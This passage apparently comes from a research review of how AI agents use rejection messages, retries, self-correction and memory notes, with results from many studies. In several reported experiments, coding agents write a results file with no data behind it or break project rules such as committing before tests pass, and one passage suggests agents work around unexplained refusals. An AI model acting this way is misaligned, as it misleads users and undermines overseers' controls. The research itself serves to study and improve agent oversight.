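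Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition, because deletion restores the context that produced the mistake, and under greedy decoding the same context always gives the same output. The result was similar in the games, where 94% of failed moves repeated an earlier failure when the harness deleted each attempt, compared with 72% with the usual record.

### The case for a clean restart

Some engineers recommend exactly this deletion. They worry about *context contamination*, meaning that a failed attempt left in the window makes later attempts worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns the worry into a mathematical model. An agent must complete T steps without an error. On the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀, so the whole attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failure the error rate rises to ε₁, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower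 probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If ε₁ is higher than ε₀, clearing the context always works better than continuing, because it returns every attempt to p₀. Whether failures really raise the error rate is an empirical question.

Yang's evidence that an agent makes more errors after a failed attempt comes from the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of issues in a software benchmark at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang calculates that, to account for the shortfall, each retry after a failure must have only an 11.3% chance of success. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on retries, about 7.1 times as high.

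The model matches the data almost perfectly, but it has one unknown and was fitted to one number, so a close match was guaranteed. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and an agent that solves the easy ones at once will gain little from further attempts at the hard ones, whatever its context contains. Yang's comparison data support this explanation. Two other agents started afresh for each attempt, so earlier failures could not contaminate later attempts, yet they fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, while the formula predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could also explain much or all of Verdent's gap.

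Randomness partly explains the disagreement with Gumaan. In Yang's model, a clean restart has the original chance of success. With greedy decoding, a second attempt from the same context repeats the first and fails again. A restart can produce a different attempt if the model chooses its words with some randomness, but Gumaan did not test that case. Deletion could also be more useful for a long attempt full of false conclusions than for a single bad tool call. *Failing to Explore* found such a case in its search tasks, where retrying without the error worked better than showing it.

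Partial deletion has mixed results. Woo and colleagues compared two ways of recording a failure, both using the same note, which restated the failed call and its error and advised what to do next. In one version, the harness removed the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message. In the other, it kept the call and put the note in a new user message after it. On the invented requests, the choice hardly mattered for most models but made a large difference for the Llama models. When a permission error meant that the agent should stop and tell the user, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 2% of cases with the call removed and 100% with it kept. It had stopped in 95% without any note, so removing the failed call made its behavior worse. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, even an explicit order not to call any more tools had no effect once the failed call was removed.

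The researchers also inserted errors into the histories of real coding sessions. A 27-billion-parameter model then took the right next step in 57.8% of cases with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it removed. A second model showed no clear difference, and the histories came from only six sessions. On this evidence, keeping the failed call helps some larger models, although the smallest ones mainly copy it.

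When a model had started repeating its drafts, Jiang and colleagues removed the older drafts and feedback, keeping only the latest draft and the feedback on it. On selected word-count tasks, this raised the chance that the next revision would be new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. On other kinds of task, with three other models, the same change sometimes made repetition worse. Escaping the loop also didn't usually lead to a correct answer. In the word-count tests, final success rose by 11 points to 22% for Llama and by 5 points to 8% for GLM. Most runs still ran out of revisions before the text met the rules.

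## What a rejection message must say for a retry to succeed

The simplest way to prompt a second attempt is to ask the model to check its own work. The harness needs no validator, only a standard request such as "review this order and fix any problems". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on four models and found that it made their answers worse. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where it often replaced a correct answer with another plausible one.

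Accuracy rose when the researchers used the answer key to stop the retries as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions, although nobody had told it what was wrong with any answer. A validator therefore helps partly by accepting correct answers, which stops the model from revising them.

Some feedback also seemed to work only because it contained instructions missing from the original prompt. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised scores from 44 to 67 on a writing task with set requirements. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Similarly, if the filing tool's description had listed the three department codes, the purchasing agent might never have written LAB.

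Newer models gain more from rereading their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro. On logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, rereading removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. The gains were smaller where checking was harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open models could also, before finishing a response, repair errors planted in their reasoning.

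However, unaided correction is unreliable. According to Woo and colleagues, *The Self-Correction Illusion* found that models often failed to correct a false claim when it appeared in their own reasoning. Moving the same claim to another part of the conversation, such as a tool result, raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. Stronger models may have fewer easy errors left to find.

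A current model might notice without help that it ordered 400 boxes instead of 40, because the laboratory's request is in its context. But it can't learn the valid department codes by rereading the order.

### When a bare rejection is enough

If feedback helps mainly by supplying missing information, a detailed message should add little when the model already has that information. Two studies of programming fit this explanation.

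*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which models had one chance to repair a faulty Python program. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs after a generic request to fix the code, and 60.4% after seeing the output of the failed tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 62.5% and 66.6%. Comments from another model imitating a human expert worked less well than the generic request.

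GPT-4o benefited from test output only on the harder set of programs, where its success rate rose from 35.7% to 42.1%. On short exercises, a generic request to fix the code worked just as well. In a smaller Java experiment with GPT-4o mini, results with the message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." did not differ significantly from results with test output. These models date from 2024, and they were correcting faulty programs supplied to them, not their own mistakes.

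Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, studied agents that turn questions into database queries. When a query failed, a model in their system normally compared it with the database's schema (the names and relationships a query may use) and wrote specific hints. Replacing these hints with the database's error text barely changed the results. Across 2,471 questions and six models, the share of exactly correct results was 20.9% with the hints and 19.9% with the raw errors.

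The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from detecting the failure and retrying. But their correction prompt also includes the schema, so the model can look up the permitted names even if the rejection message omits them.

### Four ways to reject the same order

Ray and Goyal tested messages in a setting where the model lacked this kind of information. Their harness, VeriHarness, ran 50 games from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran it from the start of the game. If a command was invalid, the harness sent a message and prompted the model for a new plan, up to a limit of four calls per game.

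The researchers compared four kinds of message. The table shows each kind, adapted to the department code in the glove order, and the number of games that two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, won with that kind of message.

| Content of the message | Version for the glove order | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | Field 4 is not valid for this order. | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value, as JSON | `{"error": "invalid_code", "location": "department", "observed": "LAB"}` | 18 | 9 |
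| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | The department field contains LAB. Use one of FAC-10, LAB-20 or OFF-30. | 35 | 29 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, as JSON | `{"error": "invalid_code", "location": "department", "observed": "LAB", "expected": "FAC-10, LAB-20, OFF-30"}` | 36 | 29 |

JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so programs can read it easily, made almost no difference to the number of wins, though the models needed slightly fewer calls with it. Most of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. The models won only 6 to 11 games on their first call, whichever message they would later receive, so most of the difference between messages arose during the retries.

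Naming the location and the wrong value added little, perhaps because the model already had both. The original error gave the number of the failed command, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan, so the experiment doesn't show that location is useless. A message that rejected the whole order without naming a field would be a fairer comparison. It may be better to leave out the wrong value, because the small models in Gumaan's tests were more likely to repeat a failed call when the error message quoted it.

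More attempts did not make up for a poor message. On 15 of the games, the limit was raised from four calls to eight. With the original error, wins stayed at four for Qwen and two for Llama. With the alternatives, wins rose from 11 to 12 for Qwen and from 9 to 11 for Llama.

Both models are small and old by late 2026, but a study of newer ones found a similar pattern. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, gave agents tool results that looked normal but contained errors, such as a negative price. A monitoring program caught many of these errors and added a note that named the problem and listed other tools the agent could use. With these notes, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models. In separate tests, removing the list of tools erased the gain, but replacing the specific diagnosis with a general warning made no detectable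 difference.

### A rule or a shorter list of choices

When a rejection message lists the allowed answers, the model could learn the rule behind them or just have fewer options to choose from. After reading the three valid codes, the purchasing agent can pick LAB-20 because it looks most like LAB, without learning that the company charges each order to the department that placed it.

In one of Ray and Goyal's games, Qwen's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open, and the harness sent back a list of 12 permitted commands. Qwen's next plan was to go east, examine the chest and "take spork from type 4 chest", which won the game. Examining the chest probably did nothing except replace the rejected command with a permitted one.

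The change to the third command is more interesting because the harness had flagged only the second. Qwen might have learned that "take" must be followed by the name of the container, but it could also have copied the full command from the list.

The overall results suggest that the list was better at preventing invalid moves than at helping the models reach the goal. Qwen ended 35 games on an invalid command with the original error and only 2 with the prose message, but it still failed to win 15 games with the prose message. In 13 of those, the final plan presumably used permitted commands that didn't lead to the goal. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it charges the office's chairs to the laboratory, using a valid code that is wrong for the order.

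The experiment can't show whether the models also learned a rule. Each game was a separate task, and no model played a second game with the first correction still in its context but no new list. A follow-up could test this by putting a different object in a drawer and checking whether the model names the drawer when it takes the object. It could also compare the models with a program that replaces each rejected command with a random one from the list. If the program won nearly as often, narrowing the options would explain most of the gain.

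A model may also accept a bad suggestion if the message makes it sound useful. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied requests that time out, leaving the agent unsure whether they went through. The agent can retry safely by reusing its *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The study added a second key that the agent did not need. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases when the second was labelled "Candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

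Listing every valid date for the glove order would be impractical, so the validator gives a format, which the model has to apply to 14 March 2027. Giving a format is closer to teaching a rule, but Ray and Goyal didn't test this kind of message, so their results for lists may not apply.

### Good explanations that models do not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use explanations that withhold the answer. When a model failed to solve a problem, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on its attempt. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, and for some tasks a full solution, but the researchers masked the answer in its feedback. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the context.

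The researchers tested Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. Detailed feedback helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

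Progress usually slowed after two to four attempts, and the models stopped short of the accuracy the researchers estimated for a model that used all the feedback correctly. Even the best models remained 15 to 25% below that level on AIME and 3 to 8% below on GPQA.

To find out why, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the task and version, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using feedback that was clear and accurate. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of its judgments. AIME was among the tasks at 100%, but only a handful of its problems can have remained unsolved. On one general knowledge test, o4-mini attributed about 30% of the failures to faulty feedback.

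When asked about the feedback, the models answered in more than 95% of cases that they understood it, and in more than 96% that they would update their beliefs.

Confidence predicted which answers would change. The researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped them by their final result and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of each group of matching answers. H is zero if every answer agrees and rises as the answers spread out. To measure improvement, the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain still possible. This rate was close to zero where entropy was low and reached 0.4 to 0.8 where it was high.

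Part of this link between confidence and resistance may come from the method, because the prompt for the 50 samples already included the feedback. A model that kept giving the same wrong answer would count as both confident and resistant. Measuring entropy before the feedback would better test whether confidence causes resistance. The prediction is still useful in practice, because a harness could sample several retries and ask a person for help if every retry repeats the rejected answer.

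To reduce the Llama 4 models' resistance to feedback, one approach raised the temperature slightly with each attempt, which made the answers more varied but seldom more accurate. Also drawing 25 answers per attempt and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy remained below the target even on multiple-choice questions. GPQA offers four options, so three different wrong answers leave only the correct one. The remaining failures suggest that the models sometimes didn't produce a new option even in 25 samples.

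The models found it even harder to apply an unfamiliar rule in one task, which was to multiply ordinary five-digit numbers as if they were hexadecimal (base 16). No model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, although both Claude versions were nearly perfect on normal multiplication. The feedback was also less reliable on this task, but the researchers estimate that the models fell short even after allowing for that.

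*Feedback Friction* and VeriHarness used different tasks and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that an explanation of an error is harder for a model to use than a list containing a valid replacement. The size of the problem in late 2026 is less certain. The strongest models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* almost always met its writing rules, but meeting a word count is a different task from giving up a wrong math answer that the model is confident in.

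### Messages that tell the agent what to do next

Some rejection messages state what the agent must do before it can take the blocked action. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules for coding agents in the operating system, where it can also detect actions hidden inside scripts. One rule stops an agent from committing code (saving it to the project's history) until the tests have passed, and the message names the test command to run.

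The study used 38 rules from real projects and 114 prepared sequences of actions that broke them. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B continued each sequence for up to five more steps, and a model judged whether the agent returned to compliance.

| Message after a detected violation | Violations detected | Agent then complied |
|---|---|---|
| The reason and what to do | 88 of 114 | 86 of 88 (97.7%) |
| A generic denial | 86 of 114 | 27 of 86 (31.4%) |

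The difference is large, and the system blocked the action in a similar number of cases with either message. Like the list of department codes, the explanatory message often contained the next step, so the agent had little to diagnose. Compliance may also have been easier because another model had written the violations, so the agent was not giving up its own choice. Compliance is a narrower result than success, since an agent can obey a rule without finishing its task.

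Explanations did more harm than generic denials when the system was wrong. In 76 further sequences that broke no rule, it wrongly interfered 18 times when it gave explanations and once when it gave generic denials. Overly broad rules caused 17 of those 18 errors. The agents may have obeyed mistaken explanations where they would have worked around an unexplained refusal.

Sometimes a retry cannot succeed, and the agent should stop. Woo and colleagues gave coding agents six tasks that required data from a service, then made the service refuse access. With the ordinary error message, agents based on two Qwen models wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although they had no data to put in it. The researchers then added a note that repeated the error, explained that retrying would not help and told the agent to inform the user. With this note, the agents reported the problem and wrote no file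 in all 12 runs.

The glove validator's message has no such instruction. If a new department without a code places an order, the agent will read that LAB-20, FAC-10 and OFF-30 are valid, and choosing any of them will get the order accepted. Adding "if none of these is the department that placed the order, ask the purchasing office" would give the agent a correct alternative to the listed codes.

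## Does a correction carry over to cases it did not mention?

The rejection message for the glove order named one delivery date and one department code. On later orders it could prevent similar errors, change nothing, or cause errors in work that used to pass. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) gives a way to tell these outcomes apart. In that study, an *editor* revises an agent's instructions or code after seeing one failure. The editor is a model, often the same one that runs the agent. The correction reaches the agent as edited text instead of a rejection message, but the same measurements would work for both.

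### Repair, spread and net change

Let *e* be the failed task that the editor sees, F the set of all tasks the old agent failed, and F_c the tasks in F that are in the same category as *e*. Y(e) is 1 if the revised agent succeeds at *e* and 0 otherwise, and Ȳ is the revised agent's success rate on a set of tasks.

*Directedness* compares the repair of the failure shown with the repair of all the others:

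d = Y(e) − Ȳ(F without e)

*Category-level spread* leaves out the failure shown. It compares the other failures in its category with failures elsewhere:

c = Ȳ(F_c without e) − Ȳ(F without F_c)

*Net change* also counts the damage, where N is the number of tasks in the test:

Δ = (failures repaired − successes broken) / N

Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent on 20 tasks and the agent fails eight, four because of dates and four because of suppliers. The editor sees one of the date failures and adds a line to the agent's instructions: "Always write dates as YYYY-MM-DD."

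| Tasks | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The date failure shown to the editor | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Other date failures | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Supplier failures | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tasks that used to pass | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Directedness is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, and spread is 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.42. The new line fixed the failure it was written for and most of the similar ones, but it broke five tasks, all letters to suppliers, where the company prefers the format "14 March 2027". Net change is (4 − 5)/20, or −0.05, so the agent's overall score fell by five percentage points.

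A single revision proves little, since the repaired supplier order was probably luck. He therefore averages each quantity over many revisions.

### 145 revisions by the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite agent code, usually their own. The system picks an agent from its archive and, in most cases, draws one of that agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the failure log and proposes an improvement, a coding agent implements it, and a benchmark scores the result.

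Choosing the target failure at random makes a fair test possible. If developers chose which failures to show, they might pick ones that looked easy to fix, and a high repair rate would then be weak evidence that the feedback helped. A randomly drawn target is no easier, on average, than the agent's other failures. In the purchasing example, the revised agent repaired four of eight failures. If the editor had ignored the failure it saw, a random target would still have had a 4/8 chance of being among those four. Adding up these probabilities over many revisions gives the number of repaired targets to expect by chance, without estimating how hard any task is.

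The public logs of six runs contained 145 revisions that He could test in this way. Twelve repaired their target, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The revised agents repaired 8.3% of targets and 11.6% of other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the lower repair rate for targets could easily be noise.

Later agents descend from earlier ones, so the 145 revisions are not independent, and He's main test allows for this. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets each time that the agent will repair the target. The odds are fair if the choice of target makes no difference. With *q* as the chance probability of a repair, *y* as the outcome (1 or 0) and λ as the size of the bet, each revision multiplies the gambler's money by

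1 + λ(y − q)

In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the paper by He counts only a result of 20 dollars or more as evidence of directedness. The average result over 20 bet sizes was 0.15 dollars.

This null result doesn't show that the feedback was useless. If one fault caused all of an agent's failures, removing it would fix the target failure and the others equally, and directedness would be zero despite a large improvement. Directedness would also be zero if the editor could not change what caused the failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine weakens the link between failure and revision by design, because its prompt asks for a general improvement and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let agents edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file, which could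 help with many tasks.

The logs make a large advantage unlikely. By He's estimate, the test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points. But the logs come from one system built on OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by late 2026.

The net change was also small. In the main run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, a typical revision fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The best agent in the archive still scored 50%. When he simulated the run with revisions that had no effect on average, the best agent typically scored 51%, because the system keeps variants that happen to score well. The simulation used figures from the same run, so it shows only that selection could be enough to produce such a score. Even so, a rising score is poor evidence that individual corrections carried over.

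### When many failures share one cause

He then ran controlled experiments in which the editor saw the failed question, the agent's response and the correct answer. In one, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions, and the same model revised the instructions after each randomly drawn failure. Some revisions started from sound instructions, and others from instructions with three planted errors, including rules to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten and to write counts in words.

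| Starting instructions | Failure shown: repaired | Other failures: repaired | Spread (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 51.9% | 27.4% | +3.6 | −19.0 |
| With planted errors | 60.7% | 24.4% | +21.1 | +5.4 |

Directedness was clear both with sound instructions and with planted errors. A correction to the sound instructions barely spread beyond the question shown (the +3.6 is within chance), and the average revision repaired about 10 questions and broke about 44. With planted errors, one deletion could repair many questions, and the average revision repaired about 21 and broke about 11.

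Much of the damage involved the length and format of answers and had little to do with reasoning. The sound instructions included a line about keeping answers short and ending them in a fixed format. Editors with no faulty rule to remove often rewrote everything, including that line. More than half of the broken answers ran too long, used the wrong format or had no answer line. Scoring the answers more leniently recovered about half of the loss.

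The planted rule about counts shows how an accurate correction can lead to the wrong lesson. The agent answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the editor concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule, although the agent had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect, and two stated the rule more firmly.

A larger study by He added *held-out* questions, which no editor saw and which were not used to choose revisions. It also prevented the editor from changing the answer format. The study tested each target with three kinds of feedback: the target itself, a different failure from the same category, and a failure from another category. For Qwen3-4B, the target's repair rate was 20.0 percentage points higher when the editor saw the target than when it saw another failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model,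 the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

Qwen's 20-point advantage nearly disappeared on the held-out questions. Averaged over both sets of starting instructions, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.8 points when the editor saw the target, and by 1.0 to 1.9 points when it saw a failure from an unrelated category. All of Qwen's gains came from instructions with a planted error. Sound instructions did not improve, even after eight revisions in a row.

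Transfer was much stronger for an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing short programs. The programs called a library of helper functions, in which He had planted bugs such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. When edits were confined to the relevant function, the revised agent fixed the target failure in 56% of cases if the editor had seen that failure, 54% if it had seen another of the same type, and 17% if it had seen one of a different type. Directedness relative to similar failures was close to zero because a correction for one failure worked almost as well on others of the same type.

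Held-out accuracy rose by 11.2 points in this setting. It still rose by 9.8 points without planted bugs, because the agent had its own bad habits, such as comparing dollars with cents, that spoiled many answers. However, the editor was told which function to change, and that guidance relied on knowledge of the bugs. When the editor could rewrite the whole library and its guide, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and about half of the usable rewrites changed nothing.

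The purchasing agent's date error resembles the shop agent's faults, because one wrong habit affects every order with a date. The purchasing agent's choice of stationer may be closer to a one-off. The results in He's paper suggest that correcting the date is more likely to help with later orders than correcting the stationer, though the starting agents in that paper also differed in ways other than the number of shared causes.

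### Showing a model its own errors

An agent's context often contains corrections that no one has turned into new instructions. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested whether a model could learn directly from such corrections. The study used four models with six to eight billion parameters and 17 text classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

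An ordinary prompt contained eight texts with their correct labels, followed by a new text. For the corrective prompt, the researchers first had the model label each of the eight examples, using the other seven as a guide. The prompt showed each text with the model's label and the correct label. It ended with the new text and the model's first guess, and the model had to supply the correct label. The researchers varied how many of the eight examples the model had got wrong.

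The corrective prompt did no better than the ordinary one when the model had made no errors, and worse as the share of errors rose. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels:

| Examples the model had got wrong | Ordinary prompt | Corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 86.0 | 12.9 |

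The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each label equal weight. Across all models and datasets, the corrective prompt was significantly worse once a quarter of the examples contained errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models about the task. A preliminary test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results.

Confusion can't fully explain a score of 12.9, because random guessing on two equally common labels would score about 50. When all eight corrections change the label, the examples also fit a simple rule that the correct label is always the one the model did not choose. A model that followed this rule would reverse its first guess every time, turning a score of 86 into roughly 14. The same arithmetic fits a set of customer reviews, where Llama's score fell from 91.1 to 8.0. The model probably learned from the corrections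 to reverse its guesses, and did so on the new text.

The exceptions are consistent with this. On DBpedia, with half of the examples corrected, three of the four models scored higher with the corrective prompt than with the ordinary one. DBpedia has 14 labels, so knowing that a guess is wrong doesn't identify the right label.

An agent's context resembles the prompts with many errors because a validator usually produces a message only when it rejects something, so most of the feedback is about errors. But a new purchase order comes without a first guess, so the agent has nothing to reverse. Rejection messages also usually include a reason, while these prompts did not.

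Showing errors can help when the answers include worked steps rather than only labels, because a model can compare the steps and find where they diverge. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave models eight mathematics problems, each with a wrong worked solution next to a correct one, then a new problem. In most of their tests, this worked better than showing only correct solutions. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 43.9% to 48.4%, and adding an explanation of each error brought no further gain (48.1%). Command R, a weaker model, fell from 77.6% to 70.1% on one set of word problems when the wrong solutions were included. The wrong solutions came from older models, so these were not corrections of the tested model's own mistakes.

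### Corrections on one problem, tests on another

The clearest gains on new problems come from corrections that leave out the wrong answer. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had models plan routes through mazes and solve similar puzzles. A simulator found the first illegal step in each plan, such as walking through a wall from cell (3,4). The researchers then added one example to the prompt, in this case that the legal moves from (3,4) are north and south. After 60 training problems, they froze the prompt and tested it on 100 new problems without further feedback.

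On a simple grid with two rooms, the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that broke no rules rose from 40% to 89%. In a harder maze, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of reaching the goal rose from 10% to 76%. Corrections written as ordinary sentences also worked, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate in the maze from 19% to 59%.

Part of the benefit came from having any correct examples. When Haiku could see a map of the maze, it succeeded 57% of the time with corrections of its own errors and 51% of the time with correct examples from randomly chosen positions. Without the map, the rates were 30% and 8%, so targeting the errors mattered more when the model had less information about the maze.

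The corrections also carried over to only some new cases. Examples from 10×10 mazes raised DeepSeek's success on 15×15 mazes from 9% to 49%, even though many positions in the larger mazes were new. Corrections about staying inside the grid carried over to other kinds of puzzle, but corrections about the layout did not. A model that has learned which moves are legal can still fail to reach the goal. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 46% of DeepSeek's corrected plans were legal and 20% reached the goal.

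Kumar and Cohen collected their corrections in advance, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on new items while the feedback was still arriving. It adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player matches cards by color, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The player is told only whether each match was right, and the next card is always different. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

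When the game was presented as text, the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched or exceeded the range of 11 human volunteers. They could evidently use a verdict on one card to choose correctly on another. But the game has only three or four possible rules, so a few verdicts are enough to find the right one. Weaker models playing with images made most of their errors after finding the rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to one that the feedback had eliminated.

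*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has hidden rules that are harder to guess. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names. The agent has to discover from its queries and the feedback on its answers that, for example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

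The benchmark compares each system's score on a question with its score on the same question from a fresh start. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier questions and feedback in its context. On average, the history gave it 25.4% of the improvement that was still possible. Frontier models therefore do transfer learning within a session, but they miss most of the available benefit. Models often relied too heavily on the latest examples, and some held on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The history also contained much more than corrections, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single rejection message.

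### Rules that carry over and choices that should not

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, separated the effect of the correction from that of the rest of the history. They let an agent fail a task, then had a simulated user give feedback until the agent's work passed. A fresh run of the agent then attempted a related task with the record of the failure, with the record including the successful repair, or with no record. The agent was based on DeepSeek V4 Flash or V4.1 Flash, depending on the type of task.

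| Type of task | No record | Failure only | Failure and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and consulting workflows | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| Banking, law and consulting, text only | 47% | 45% | 45% |
| Banking, law and consulting, with the earlier task's files | 44% | 42% | 41% |

In the workflows, the agent passed 44 percentage points more tasks with the repaired record than with the record of the failure, and 25 points more than with no record. The 44-point gain overstates the benefit of the correction, because the uncorrected record had made the agent worse. Of the 46 tasks that the agent failed with the uncorrected record but passed with the repaired one, it had also passed 22 with no record.

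In the text-only banking, law and consulting tasks, adding the repair left the average unchanged, but ten tasks changed from failure to success and ten from success to failure. Each condition ran only once per task, so some of these changes may be random.

The corrections that carried over often involved a procedure that stayed the same from case to case. In one set of workflows, the agent had to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards. With the repair in the record, violations of this rule fell from 55 to 2, even when the new customer needed a different decision.

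Other corrections carried over when they should not have. In one financial task, the user had approved a valuation that discounted cash flows from the end of the year. The next task explicitly required discounting from the middle of the year. The agent calculated both versions, then submitted the one approved in the earlier task. The agent had passed this second task when it did not have the record.

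A saved note such as "Use department code LAB-20" could likewise be misapplied when another department places an order. Zhang and Lin propose storing each correction with the conditions that made it valid, so that the agent can check whether they still hold. They have not yet tested whether this prevents agents from misapplying corrections without also blocking useful ones.

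## Does a correction outlast the session through notes and memory?

On Friday the purchasing agent corrects its date and its department code. When a new session starts on Monday, neither correction is in the context unless the harness loads a note about it. Getting a useful note from Friday to Monday takes five steps, and each can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail with purchase orders |
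|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent treats the rejection as worth keeping | The second attempt passes, and the agent moves on to pipettes without saving anything |
| Wording | The note states the rule and when it applies | The note reads "Use department code LAB-20", which is wrong for the office |
| Storing | The note goes into a file that lasts | Another agent saves its own version of the file and overwrites the note |
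| Retrieving | The harness loads the note when it matters | The harness searches for notes about chairs and misses the one about dates |
| Applying | The agent follows the note | The note is in the window, but the agent writes 05/04/2027 anyway |

A note can also go out of date. In *The State of Agent Memory*, Bronsdon (2026) describes an agent that told him a vendor's approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier. Writing in his newsletter, which is sponsored by a seller of memory software, he says that maintaining notes is the hard part and that most products save, recall and reuse them well enough. Recent tests, however, have found failures in those three steps too.

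### From single lessons to playbooks

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, is an early version of the idea. According to *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), it stores written lessons from failed attempts and appends each new lesson to the earlier ones. After the glove order, such a lesson might read "I wrote the day first; the form needs YYYY-MM-DD." If the agent only adds lessons, a wrong one stays in the list.

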